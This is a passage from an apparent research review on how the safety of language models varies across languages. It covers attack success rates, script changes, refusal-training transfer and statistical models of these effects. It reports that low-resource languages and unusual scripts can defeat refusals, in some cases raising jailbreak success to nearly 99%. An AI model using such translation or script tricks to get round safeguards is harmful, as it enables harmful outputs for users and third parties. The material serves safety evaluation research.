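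Safety fell sharply between the second and third tiers rather than declining steadily from tier to tier. The second tier contains Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese, and the third contains Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili. Ifebi and colleagues presented the requests in four forms, including plain translation and a mixture of English and the other language, and checked whether each model mostly refused or mostly complied for each combination of language and form. Llama mostly refused in 80% of combinations in the first tier, 75% in the second and 31% in the third. Aya fell from 75% in each of the first two tiers to 31% in the third, and Qwen fell from 88% in the second to 50% in the third. With only four languages in each of these two tiers, the drop can be located only approximately, but some kind of threshold would explain why linear relationships with resource level often fit poorly.

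Script had an even larger effect. Llama's ASR in Hindi rose from 15% in the usual script to 99% in a script that speakers don't normally use for the language. Aya's ASR in Korean rose from 14% to 98%. Typological distance, language family and the amount of web text are properties of the language, so they are the same for both versions of a request and can't explain the difference. Hidden states can differ between the two versions, so a measure of internal similarity might detect the problem if researchers compute it from text in the script they are testing.

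The results for languages that already use the Latin alphabet are harder to believe. Qwen's ASR in Scottish Gaelic fell from 90% to 0% in the changed-script condition, although converting Gaelic to Latin letters should change almost nothing. The figures for Aya are also contradictory. It supposedly complied in 95% of the combinations in the lowest tier but had an ASR of 0% in two of that tier's languages in the changed-script condition. The effect in Hindi and Korean is large enough that problems like these don't undermine it, but the exact rates in the lowest tier are less reliable.

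### Separating the model, the request and the language

A model with an ASR of 20% in Javanese might be unsafe in every language or less safe in Javanese specifically, or the test might contain difficult prompts or bad translations. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes with item response theory, which examiners use to estimate a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty from the same set of answers. Here the pupils are models, the questions are harmful prompts and a correct answer is a safe one.

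The researchers, at Stanford University, tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They ran most of them with four settings for how randomly the model chooses its words, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered the 315 MultiJail prompts ten times in each of ten languages, for a total of 1.9 million answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged whether the answers were safe. The formula for the probability of a safe answer from model j to prompt i in language L is:

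P(safe) = σ( αᵢ × [ (θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL) ] )

As in DPO, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The other symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θⱼ | How safe model j is in general |
| δⱼL | How much safer (or less safe, if negative) model j is in language L than in English |
| βᵢ | How hard it is to answer prompt i safely in English |
| γL | Extra difficulty of language L for all models and prompts |
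| τᵢL | Extra difficulty of prompt i in language L, beyond what the prompt and the language each contribute |
| αᵢ | How sharply prompt i separates safer models from less safe ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. For an invented model with θ = 1 and a prompt with β = −1 and α = 1, the bracket equals 2, so the model gives a safe answer 88% of the time. If another language has γ = 0.5 and the prompt has τ = 1.5 in that language, the bracket falls to 0 and the probability to 50%. A model with δ = −2 would also fall to 50%, even if the language and the translation caused no difficulty. These two cases look identical for a single model and prompt, but many answers can distinguish them, because a low δ affects the same model on other prompts, while a high τ affects other models on the same prompt.

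It is harder to tell a difficult language from a collection of difficult prompts. Zhang and colleagues kept τ close to zero for 40 "anchor" prompts that behaved similarly across languages, and their estimation method pulled the other values of τ towards zero unless there was strong evidence against this. This usually worked well in simulations. But when half of the prompts were harder and none were easier, 60% of the prompts chosen as anchors were unsuitable. The split between γ and τ is therefore less certain than the other estimates.

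### Models that are least safe in English

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 configurations of Grok, all 4 of DeepSeek and 2 of Claude's 5. Different settings of the same model behave very similarly, so it is better to count each model once, at its standard settings. Counted that way, English was the least safe language for 6 of the 16 models. Across the Grok configurations, the ASR was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. In the versions of Grok that don't reason before answering, it was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The GPT models followed the older pattern and were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

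On XSafety, a second multilingual dataset, English was the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations. Eight of these were GPT configurations that hadn't shown this pattern on MultiJail, so the pattern isn't a fixed property of a model family. The cause is unknown. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently. They think it's unlikely that the prompts are more effective in English because they were originally written in it.

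Grok's baseline results mean that closeness to English can't be used as a general stand-in for baseline safety. If refusals came only from safety training in English, and its effect weakened with distance from English, then English should be the safest language, which doesn't fit Grok's results. Because these are baseline figures, they don't show whether Grok's English safety training transferred to other languages.

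The models tested were mostly small or fast commercial versions, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results may not apply to the same companies' largest models. The overall ASR was also low for most of them, between 2.3% and 6.6% for every Claude, GPT and DeepSeek configuration. When the ASR is this low, the choice of judge can affect it as much as the language does. GPT-4o mini's ASR was 6.6% when GPT-5.2 judged its answers and 9.7% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

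Language alone barely predicted whether a particular answer would be safe. Zhang and colleagues scored forecasts by AUC, the chance that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen safe answer above a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing gives 0.5. A forecast based only on the average rate for the language scored 0.53, while the full item response model scored 0.94. When the researchers left out all the data for one language, the item response model still scored 0.875 on that language, because it could use data on the language models and prompts from the other nine languages.

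Differences among models and among prompts were thus much larger than differences among languages. Researchers who test each language with different prompts could easily mistake differences in prompt difficulty for an effect of language. Testing each prompt repeatedly also matters, because in low-resource languages the models more often refused a prompt on some attempts and answered it on others.

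Zhang and colleagues also found that models that refuse one kind of harmful request tend to refuse other kinds. In a factor analysis of the MultiJail answers, the main factor was more than seven times as strong as the next. This fits the idea that refusal depends on a shared mechanism, which would make transfer more likely. The pattern was weaker on XSafety, where the ratio was only 3.3.

### How much bad translations explain

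Poor translation could make a model look unsafe by changing the meaning of the prompt. Native speakers rated 945 MultiJail translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and found notable problems or worse in 11%. But automatic measures of translation quality had a correlation of only about −0.10 with τ, so translation quality explained around 1% of the variation in τ between prompts that remained after accounting for language. The native speakers' ratings had a correlation of −0.01 with τ.

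Bad translations still caused some of the most extreme values. In one, a question about stealing a car became a question about warming one up, and that prompt accounts for 7 of the 15 largest values of τ in the dataset. A model that answers the mistranslated question may be behaving correctly, even if the test counts its answer as a failure.

It also weakens another of the paper's findings, that large gaps are concentrated in physical crimes such as theft. Among the 100 largest values of τ, the average for theft is 4.0, compared with 2.2 for discrimination. Removing the car prompt lowers the theft average to about 2.1. Prompts about weapons still average 2.7, so there may be a real difference between physical and abstract harms, but it is much smaller than it first appears.

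Some prompts had large gaps despite perfect translations. Native speakers examined 30 of these and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution or a phrase that sounds less threatening in the other language. Translated tests also miss dangers that exist only locally. Lemofouet and colleagues cite examples from Inuwa-Dutse (2025) in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, answering in Hausa, described toxic local products as safe for people. A dataset translated from English would probably not contain such a question.

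### When a low attack success rate means incomprehension

A model can seem safer in some languages because it doesn't understand harmful requests well enough to help with them. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) studied this problem in models that accept both images and text. Two of them, PALO and PARROT, learned most of their languages late in training, from translated instructions. They gave harmful answers to between 24% and 33% of written requests in high-resource languages such as English and Spanish. PALO seemed much safer in Bengali and Urdu, where its rates were only 6% and 4%.

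But PALO rarely refused in Bengali or Urdu either. It often described things that weren't in the image or repeated meaningless filler, and the judge counted these answers as safe because they contained nothing harmful. Malik and colleagues call this "safety-by-failure". Qwen3-VL, whose developers included many languages throughout training, had the opposite pattern, with an ASR of 3% in English, 13% in Hindi and 16% in Bengali. PALO apparently had a similar weakness in Bengali but understood the language too poorly for it to show.

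Qwen3-VL is also newer and built on a different language model, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. When Qwen3-VL had to read the request from an image, it refused between 4% and 21% of the time and gave harmful answers between 5% and 16% of the time, depending on the language, so most of its answers were neither refusals nor harmful.

Excluding unclear answers reverses the ranking of Hmong and Zulu in the GPT-4 results from 2023. Hmong looks safer by ASR (29%, against 53% for Zulu), but two-thirds of GPT-4's answers in Hmong were unclear, and it refused only 4.6% of the requests. Among the answers that Yong and colleagues could classify as either harmful or a refusal, 86% were harmful in Hmong and 76% in Zulu. GPT-4 was therefore worse at refusing in Hmong, although reporting only ASR would suggest the opposite.

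A model can also look less safe than it is because it misunderstands requests. Ifebi and colleagues counted every coherent answer as a success for the attacker unless a classifier labelled it a refusal, and found an ASR of 96% for Qwen2.5 7B in Swahili. Atil and colleagues counted only answers that a judge model labelled harmful, and found 36% for the same model on requests from the same collection. A coherent answer to a misunderstood request would count as a success in the first study but not in the second, which probably explains a large part of the 60-point difference. The studies also used different translations and judges.

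Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok appeared safer in low-resource languages than in English because it didn't understand the prompts. They had GPT-4.1 mini look for answers showing that Grok hadn't understood the prompt's language. It found them in 4.0% of cases in Javanese, 1.8% in Swahili and 0.7% in Bengali, or 2.2% overall. Removing these answers raised the ASR in Javanese from 15.4% to 16.1%, still well below the 22.3% for English. Incomprehension would have to account for about 45% of the Bengali answers to explain the whole gap between English and Bengali.

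The check is strong evidence that Grok didn't completely fail to understand the prompts, but it would miss subtler misunderstandings. GPT-4.1 mini had instructions to count any refusal, and any answer that engaged with the content, as a sign that Grok had understood. If Grok recognised only a suspicious word in a Javanese prompt and refused because of it, the refusal would still count as understanding. The researchers didn't check the other four model families on the same scale, so the 2.2% figure can't be applied to them, and especially not to small open models in languages such as Hmong or Guarani.

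## Do typological and family distances predict where safety fails?

Typological distance has so far been a poor predictor of where models are unsafe, although it predicts fairly well how ordinary language skills transfer. The most direct test found slightly fewer harmful answers in more distant languages. One large commercial evaluation found a clearer pattern by language family, though the amount of text in each language could explain it.

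### What other tasks suggest

The expectation that language distance predicts where safety fails comes from ordinary tasks. In the multilingual BERT experiment by Philippy and colleagues, syntactic and genealogical distance had the strongest rank correlations with accuracy in new languages of all the URIEL distances. The correlations were weaker for geographic distance (−0.32) and phonological distance (−0.27), and weaker still for the difference between sound inventories (−0.13). When English was the only source language, as it usually is in safety training, the Pearson correlation between accuracy and syntactic distance was −0.74, compared with −0.32 across all language pairs. The English figure comes from only 14 target languages.

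The distances rank similarly in newer models. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) found that, of three URIEL distances, syntactic distance best predicted how fine-tuning transfers, while sound inventories had no significant effect.

*The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) suggests that whether distance predicts transfer depends on what is being transferred. The study trained classifiers on a model's hidden states to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in 17 languages. Classifiers trained on one language did worse in more distant languages, with a correlation of −0.66. But steering, which changes the model's behaviour by altering its hidden states, did not weaken in proportion to distance. Safety training also has to change behaviour, so classifier accuracy may be a poor guide to how it transfers.

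A single distance also discards most of what linguists know about two languages. Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, tried to predict the results of ATLAS, a study of how much pretraining on one language helps a model with another. They used 24 languages, which form 552 ordered pairs. Some of their forecasts used a linear formula and others a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. To test each forecast, they held out every pair that involved one language, fitted the forecast to the remaining pairs, and repeated this for each language.

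| Information used | Method | Correlation with actual transfer | Variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 387 typological features | Forest | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Script, family, branch, region and size of Wikipedia | Forest | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Typological similarity, script, genealogical and geographic distance | Linear | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| URIEL's six distances | Linear | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Typological similarity alone | Linear | 0.04 | −0.01 |

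A negative R² means that the forecast did worse than guessing the average every time.

The contrast between 0.49 and almost nothing is partly due to the method. A linear formula can only fit a steady rise or fall in transfer with distance, while a forest can use the features to identify individual languages and fit patterns such as English helping most other languages. In this test, the forest had always been trained on other pairs containing one of the two languages. When both were new, the correlation fell from 0.71 to 0.41. A forest with no typological features did nearly as well as the one with 387, and Harmsen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between them.

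Poorly documented languages, for which developers most need forecasts, cause a further problem. In a larger set of 27 languages, the correlation for pairs of new languages was 0.51. It dropped to about zero when the researchers added Central Kurdish, for which one of their two databases had only 8% of the features.

### Tasks closer to safety

Detecting hate speech is more like safety training, because the model has to recognise harm. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) trained a separate version of Llama 3 8B on hate-speech data in each of 14 languages and tested each version in the other 13. The score in the new language had a rank correlation of 0.46 with typological similarity, 0.35 with the overlap between the periods when the posts were collected, and −0.19 with the difference in dataset size.

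These correlations use raw scores, so they also reflect how hard each language's test was. A model trained and tested in English scored 96 out of 100, while one trained and tested in Korean scored 75. Some pairs contradict the trend. Training in Indonesian gave a score of 79 in Persian, an unrelated language, almost as good as the 80 from training in Persian. Bengali is distantly related to German, but training in Bengali gave only 42 in German. Bokaei and colleagues suggest that shared religious and political themes might explain some of these exceptions, but they didn't measure this. When they read individual examples, they found that explicit abuse transferred even between distant languages, while insults that relied on local history often did not.

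Transfer from reinforcement learning seems to depend less on the distance between languages. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models on puzzles whose answers a computer can check, using one of 11 languages at a time. Performance on French puzzles improved by an average of 25.6 percentage points after training in French, 24.6 after Spanish and 19.3 after Swahili. These results fit the idea that close languages help most, but most of the benefit didn't depend on choosing a related language.

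Swahili itself benefited much less from training in other languages. Training in Swahili improved it by 32.2 points, compared with 20.5 for training in Telugu, the best of the other ten languages, and 17.3 for English. Telugu is no more closely related to Swahili than English is. The models in this comparison were also rewarded for reasoning in English whatever the puzzle's language, which may have made transfer more even than it would be in safety training.

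Unlearning trains a model to stop giving out particular knowledge, so like refusal training, it suppresses answers the model could otherwise give. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) tested it in ten languages with Aya Expanse 8B. Syntactic distance was the URIEL measure most closely related to transfer, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.40 depending on the method, corresponding to about an eighth to a sixth of the variation. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports better transfer between languages that share a script or family. It also reports that transfer between two languages differs by direction, depending on how well pretraining covered each one. A distance is the same in both directions, so it can't predict those differences.

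Language distance can't predict the effect of script either. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), unlearning with questions in Romanised Hindi had only a weak effect on questions in the usual Hindi script, and vice versa.

In these studies, typological distance has a modest advantage as a predictor on tasks close to safety. Krasnodębska and colleagues report that refusal training also transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. If the same relationship determined baseline safety, finished models would give more harmful answers in languages farther from the one they were trained to refuse in.

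### Eight assistants in thirteen languages

Da Silva and Westphall tested a version of this prediction on eight assistants, two each for Portuguese, Italian, Swedish and Bulgarian. In each pair, one model was newer or had better-documented safety training. They machine-translated harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard safety test, into 13 languages. Each request was a single message with no other jailbreak technique. They translated the answers back into English and counted an answer as harmful if StrongREJECT's automatic judge scored it above zero. Each model received 4,021 requests, or about 309 per language.

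They set out three hypotheses in advance. The first was that ASR would rise with distance from the language in which the model specialised. The second was that ASR would be lower in languages where the model was more specialised. The third was that distance would remain a stronger and more stable predictor than specialisation when both were in the same equation.

To measure specialisation, they used BELEBELE, a reading test with the same multiple-choice questions in many languages. A model's score in a language combined its accuracy with how often it chose the same answer as in its main language. The score measures how well a model understands a language but does not directly measure the model's safety.

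The main analysis was a mixed-effects logistic regression. If π is the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request in a particular language, the equation is:

log( π / (1 − π) ) = α + δ_M + β₁ × distance + β₂ × specialisation + u_k + u_L

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a harmful answer. The terms on the right are:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | The overall starting level |
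| δ_M | How much more or less often model M gives harmful answers |
| β₁ | The effect of one standard deviation more distance from the model's main language |
| β₂ | The effect of one standard deviation more specialisation |
| u_k | How much more or less often request k succeeds, in any language |
| u_L | How much more or less often requests in language L succeed, with any model |

The u terms are random effects, which the method keeps close to zero unless the data strongly support a larger value. Because u_L accounts for whatever makes a language risky in every model, β₁ depends largely on comparing the same language across models with different specialities. For example, Danish is 0.25 from Swedish but 0.50 from Portuguese, so the first hypothesis predicts that Danish requests will be relatively less successful with the Swedish models.

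The estimated effect of distance, β₁, was −0.117, an odds ratio of 0.89 per standard deviation (95% interval 0.85 to 0.93). One standard deviation more distance would lower a request's success rate from 40% to about 37%. This effect was small and opposite to what the first hypothesis predicted. Specialisation also had the opposite effect from the one predicted, but its effect was much larger, with an odds ratio of 3.11, enough to raise a 40% success rate to about 67%. The third hypothesis also failed.

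The average hides a sharp division between models. Rates in this table are percentages, and the last column gives the rank correlation between distance from the model's main language and ASR:

| Model | Main language | ASR in main language | ASR in English | ASR in Swahili | Correlation with distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagui-7B | Portuguese | 92 | 98 | 9 | −0.53 |
| LLaMAntino-2 | Italian | 67 | 65 | 3 | −0.72 |
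| GPT-SW3 | Swedish | 59 | 73 | 3 | −0.68 |
| AI Sweden Llama-3 | Swedish | 73 | 72 | 9 | −0.56 |
| BgGPT-7B | Bulgarian | 90 | 94 | 13 | −0.36 |
| Sabiá-3 | Portuguese | 5 | 1 | 36 | 0.52 |
| LLaMAntino-3-ANITA | Italian | 8 | 1 | 41 | 0.16 |
| BgGPT-Gemma-2-9B | Bulgarian | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0.42 |

The correlation is negative for all five permissive models, which answer most harmful requests in their main language, and positive for all three safer ones. To accept the first hypothesis, Da Silva and Westphall also required the effect of distance to have the same sign in both models of each pair. Only the Swedish pair met that condition, with a negative slope in both models. In their conclusion, they write that this pair kept the "expected" sign, but they had predicted a positive one.

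### Why Swahili is both the safest and the least safe language

In Swahili, the permissive models had ASRs of 3% to 13%, lower than in almost any other language, while the safer models had ASRs of 18% to 41%, higher than in any other. Of the languages in the study, Swahili is also the farthest from Swedish and Bulgarian, so it strongly influences the correlations for those models.

The most likely explanation is that a low ASR can come from either refusal or incomprehension. This also fits the results for PALO and Qwen3-VL, the image models that Malik and colleagues tested in Bengali. The permissive models rarely refuse in languages they know, so their ASR mostly measures how well they can answer, and they answer badly in Swahili. The safer models refuse most requests in languages they know. In Swahili they apparently understand enough to help but refuse much less often.

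The specialisation scores support this. The permissive models gave more harmful answers in languages they understood better, with rank correlations from 0.59 to 0.86. For the safer models, the correlations were negative (−0.67, −0.33 and −0.07). Atil and colleagues also found a negative correlation, −0.70, between accuracy and ASR. Combining the two groups of models could produce almost any overall relationship, depending on how many of each were included.

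The reported refusal rates don't show whether LLaMAntino-2 refused a request or failed to understand it. Outside Italian, it gave harmful answers to 49.6% of requests and had a refusal rate of 49.9%, which leaves only 0.5% for nonsensical answers. But the model answered 65% of harmful requests in English, so it's hard to believe that it understood the Swahili ones and deliberately refused 97% of them. The judge probably counted many failed answers as refusals.

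Comprehension doesn't explain everything, though. LLaMAntino-3-ANITA and the AI Sweden model both derive from Llama 3 8B, but their ASRs in Swahili were 41% and 9%. The AI Sweden model gave harmful answers to between 69% and 73% of requests in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and English, and to no more than 30% in any other language. Its later training evidently made it much more willing or able to answer in some languages than in others. If so, its Swedish training also made it more compliant with harmful requests in the closest languages. Distance could therefore predict how training transfers, but if the training made the model less safe, safety would be worse in closer languages than in distant ones.

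### Distance from the wrong language

The study measures distance from the language in which a model specialises, but the model may have learned to refuse in a different one. Da Silva and Westphall acknowledge that specialised assistants may inherit safety training from base models trained mostly in English. The results give this some support, since Sabiá-3 and LLaMAntino-3-ANITA are both safer in English than in their main language. If their refusals came from English training, distance from Portuguese or Italian would be the wrong thing to measure.

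The paper includes a model that allows a fairer test. As a reference, the researchers also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which they describe as aligned to English. Its ASR was 3% in English. The other 12 languages are listed here from nearest to farthest from English, with tied languages sharing the average of their ranks:

| Language | Distance from English | Rank by distance | ASR (%) | Rank by ASR |
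|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 0.37 | 1 | 13 | 9 |
| Portuguese | 0.41 | 2 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Norwegian | 0.44 | 3 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Swedish | 0.45 | 4 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Bulgarian | 0.46 | 5.5 | 20 | 10 |
| Ukrainian | 0.46 | 5.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Spanish | 0.47 | 7.5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Finnish | 0.47 | 7.5 | 25 | 11 |
| Italian | 0.48 | 9 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Arabic | 0.49 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Russian | 0.50 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Swahili | 0.55 | 12 | 39 | 12 |

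If d is the difference between a language's two ranks and n is the number of languages, the rank correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / ( n × (n² − 1) ) = 1 − 6 × 248 / 1,716 = 0.13

This correlation was calculated for this report from the paper's published distances and rates. Adjusting for ties leaves it the same to two decimal places. Without Swahili, it falls from positive to −0.14. Danish is the nearest language to English, but its ASR is higher than that of Spanish, Italian, Arabic or Russian.

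The same calculation for the three safer assistants gives 0.14 for LLaMAntino-3-ANITA, −0.01 for Sabiá-3 and −0.13 for BgGPT-Gemma. So measuring distance from English instead of the main language still doesn't support the hypothesis.

The result doesn't rule out a link between distance and safety failures either. With 12 languages, a rank correlation must reach about 0.59 to be clearly distinguishable from chance, so a moderate relationship could easily go unnoticed. Apart from Swahili, all the distances lie between 0.37 and 0.50, where URIEL+ is not very reliable. Ten of the 13 languages are Indo-European, and Swahili is the only one with little digital text. Translation adds more noise, especially in Finnish, which accounted for 20 of the 48 translations the researchers discarded.

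These are also results for baseline safety, so they cannot show how much safety training improved each language.

### Language families

In the reference model's results, family relationship predicts safety failures no better than typology does. The average ASR, again calculated from the published rates, was 9% for the three other Germanic languages, 7% for the three Romance languages and 11% for the three Slavic ones. If family distance predicted safety, the Germanic languages would have been the safest, because English is Germanic. The three non-Indo-European languages, Arabic, Finnish and Swahili, averaged 25%, but Arabic's rate was 10%, the same as Portuguese's.

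*Lost in Translation?* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that safety collapses in Indic languages as linguistic distance grows. It compares these languages with French, German and Spanish, using results from a different study whose larger models refused more than 80% of harmful requests in each language. The smaller models in *Lost in Translation?* refused only 39% of the paper's own prompts in English, where distance can't be the cause. The paper calls this a conceptual comparison, which can't separate the effect of the languages from the effect of the models.

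The broadest evidence comes from Welo Data, a company that sells multilingual safety evaluation. Its report, *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety*, covers more than 210,000 answers from ten models to prompts machine-translated from English into 78 low-resource languages. The underlying research paper, *Global Security Blind Spots*, mentions 79 languages because it includes English. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. For example, if the Indo-European rate were 20%, the rate in the two African families would be about 29% to 32%.

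Genealogical distance from English can't account for this pattern. Austronesian languages are just as unrelated to English as Niger-Congo languages, but Welo Data found a relatively small gap for them. The usual order of subject, verb and object had no meaningful effect either, though word order is only one of hundreds of typological features. Welo Data attributes the pattern to how much data exists for a family's languages and how well models represent them. Many Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages have very little data even compared with other low-resource languages. Machine translation is probably also worse in those languages, which could raise or lower the rates.

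Translation raised the rate of unsafe answers by 20 to 25 points in the most affected group of models and by less than 6 points in the least affected group, which was unsafe in every language.

Other recent tests found smaller differences between languages. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) included two Niger-Congo languages, isiZulu and Kiswahili (Swahili). Only the DeepSeek model had a harmful-answer rate above 10%, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. English had the lowest rate in every model, but the overall effect of language was not statistically significant. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated the MultiJail test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026 and found unsafe rates of 24.5% in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones. This small average gap leaves little for any measure of distance to explain, although individual models may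 still have large gaps.

The direction of the difference can also vary between models. Zhang and colleagues found 22 model configurations that were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested models as agents, which carry out tasks over several turns. Compared with English, Gemini 3 Flash was more vulnerable to misuse in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, while Qwen3-Next was less vulnerable in Hindi and Telugu. Hindi and Urdu have almost the same grammar and belong to the same branch of their language family, so they are about equally far from English in both typological and family distance.

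## When a model is trained to refuse in one language, which other languages benefit?

Refusal training in English makes models safer in many other languages, and sometimes works better than training in those languages directly. The most detailed evidence comes from the RefusEU experiments by Krasnodębska and colleagues, which compared 12 European languages as both training sources and targets. The choice of source language had a large effect, much larger than whether the source and target belonged to the same language family.

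### One training language at a time

To limit the influence of earlier safety training, Krasnodębska and colleagues started from public versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B that no longer had a working refusal direction. Averaged over the 12 languages, the 8B version gave harmful answers to 59% of the test requests and the 70B version to 68%.

They trained 12 copies of the 8B model with DPO, each on 2,889 answer pairs in a single language. They then tested every copy on 1,400 harmful requests in each of the 12 languages, 100 for each of 14 kinds of harm. The requests cover the same crimes and styles in every language, but a model wrote them separately in each language rather than translating them, so one language's test may be harder than another's.

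This table shows the results for eight of the source languages and eight of the targets. All figures are ASRs in percent. The last column, which was calculated for this report, is the average ASR across the 11 languages other than the source.

| Training language | English | Italian | Spanish | Portuguese | Czech | Slovak | Lithuanian | Latvian | Average of the other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
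| None | 74.7 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 70.2 | 58.8 | 62.1 | 41.9 | 53.9 | – |
| English | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| French | 1.1 | 13.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Spanish | 6.6 | 7.6 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 18.0 | 23.8 | 8.9 |
| Portuguese | 5.3 | 13.9 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 7.8 | 23.7 | 20.9 | 26.1 | 12.1 |
| Czech | 10.5 | 15.5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 6.1 | 16.1 | 18.8 | 8.9 |
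| Slovak | 17.6 | 8.4 | 10.1 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 16.6 | 17.5 | 11.7 |
| Lithuanian | 26.6 | 14.1 | 18.6 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 12.3 | 5.0 | 13.8 | 16.0 |
| Latvian | 35.0 | 18.1 | 26.1 | 22.1 | 23.9 | 18.4 | 18.0 | 8.1 | 22.0 |

Every source language helped every target, but by very different amounts. English was the best source and Latvian the worst. In seven of the 11 other languages, English training produced a lower attack success rate than training in the language itself. In Portuguese, for example, the rate was 0.4% after English training and 4.9% after Portuguese training. The other four languages, German, French, Czech and Slovenian, did better with their own data.

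Transfer also depended heavily on direction. Training in English reduced the ASR in Latvian to 6.2%, while training in Latvian left the ASR in English at 35.0%. Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference alone. Resource level explains transfer somewhat better. Training in the six languages that Krasnodębska and colleagues class as high-resource left an average ASR of 7.5% in other languages, compared with 13.1% for the six low-resource ones. But training in Portuguese or Italian, both classed as high-resource, transferred less well than training in Polish or Czech.

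### Separating the source, the target and the match between them

Portuguese training left an ASR of 26% in Latvian. Perhaps Portuguese is a poor source, perhaps Latvian is a difficult target, or perhaps the two are a bad match. Only a bad match would have anything to do with the distance between them. A simple additive model can separate these explanations:

predicted ASR = overall average + source effect + target effect

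The source effect is how much higher or lower the ASR tends to be after training in a given language, whatever the target. The target effect is how much higher or lower the ASR tends to be in a given test language, whatever the source, so it also includes differences in test difficulty. The estimates below were calculated for this report from the full published table, using the 132 combinations in which source and target differ.

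The overall average is 10.31%. Spanish is a slightly better source than average (−1.56 points), and Portuguese is an easier target (−3.19 points). The predicted rate for Portuguese requests after Spanish training is 10.31 − 1.56 − 3.19 = 5.56%. The actual rate was 1.93%, 3.6 points lower, so Spanish training helped Portuguese more than the two general effects would suggest.

The model accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in ASR (R² = 0.68). The source language alone accounts for 46% and the target language alone for 17%. Facts about the language pair could explain at most the remaining variation, some of which must be chance.

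| Source → target | Predicted ASR (%) | Actual ASR (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish → Portuguese | 5.6 | 1.9 | −3.6 |
| Portuguese → Spanish | 9.8 | 2.1 | −7.7 |
| Czech → Slovak | 9.6 | 6.1 | −3.5 |
| Slovak → Czech | 9.2 | 4.6 | −4.6 |
| Lithuanian → Latvian | 24.8 | 13.8 | −11.0 |
| Latvian → Lithuanian | 27.0 | 18.0 | −9.0 |
| French → Italian | 3.6 | 13.4 | +9.8 |
| Slovak → Slovenian | 11.5 | 17.1 | +5.6 |

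Transfer was better than predicted in both directions for three pairs of closely related languages, which supports the idea that relatedness helps. But French and Italian are also related, and French training worked much worse in Italian than in any other language. Slovak training had a similar problem in Slovenian. In all eight rows, the difference between the actual and predicted results has the same sign whether the prediction adds the source and target effects or multiplies them.

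The evidence is weaker for Polish and Czech, which Krasnodębska and colleagues give as an example of good transfer. Czech training lowered the Polish ASR to 3.9%, compared with a predicted 8.2%. But after Polish training, the Czech ASR was 5.6%, almost exactly the predicted 5.9%.

The RefusEU languages belong to four branches of Indo-European: Germanic, Romance, Slavic and Baltic. Across all 28 combinations of two languages from the same branch, the ASR was on average only 1.4 points lower than predicted, and Lithuanian and Latvian account for half of that advantage. The 12 Romance combinations had no advantage on average. Some pairs from different branches also differed greatly from the prediction. Latvian training helped German 8.5 points more than predicted, almost as much as it helped Lithuanian, and Italian training left the ASR in Slovak 13 points above the prediction.

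The typical gap between prediction and result is 4.6 points, so a single gap of three or four points means little. Krasnodębska and colleagues also ran only one training run per source language, and a second run could give somewhat different numbers. All 12 languages are Indo-European and use the Latin alphabet, so the results don't cover transfer between unrelated languages or across scripts.

### How much each language gained from English

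A low ASR after training doesn't always mean a large gain, because the languages started with different ASRs. The next table covers English training alone. The fall in points and the share of harmful answers removed are this report's calculations from the published rates.

| Target | 8B ASR before (%) | 8B ASR after (%) | Fall (points) | Share of harmful answers removed (%) | 8B answers in the prompt's language (%) | 70B ASR after (%) |
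|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 70.2 | 0.4 | 69.9 | 99 | 99.5 | 1.4 |
| Spanish | 73.5 | 0.4 | 73.0 | 99 | 99.9 | 0.2 |
| Polish | 79.0 | 2.0 | 76.9 | 97 | 75.9 | 2.1 |
| Slovenian | 58.2 | 2.1 | 56.1 | 96 | 43.7 | 19.8 |
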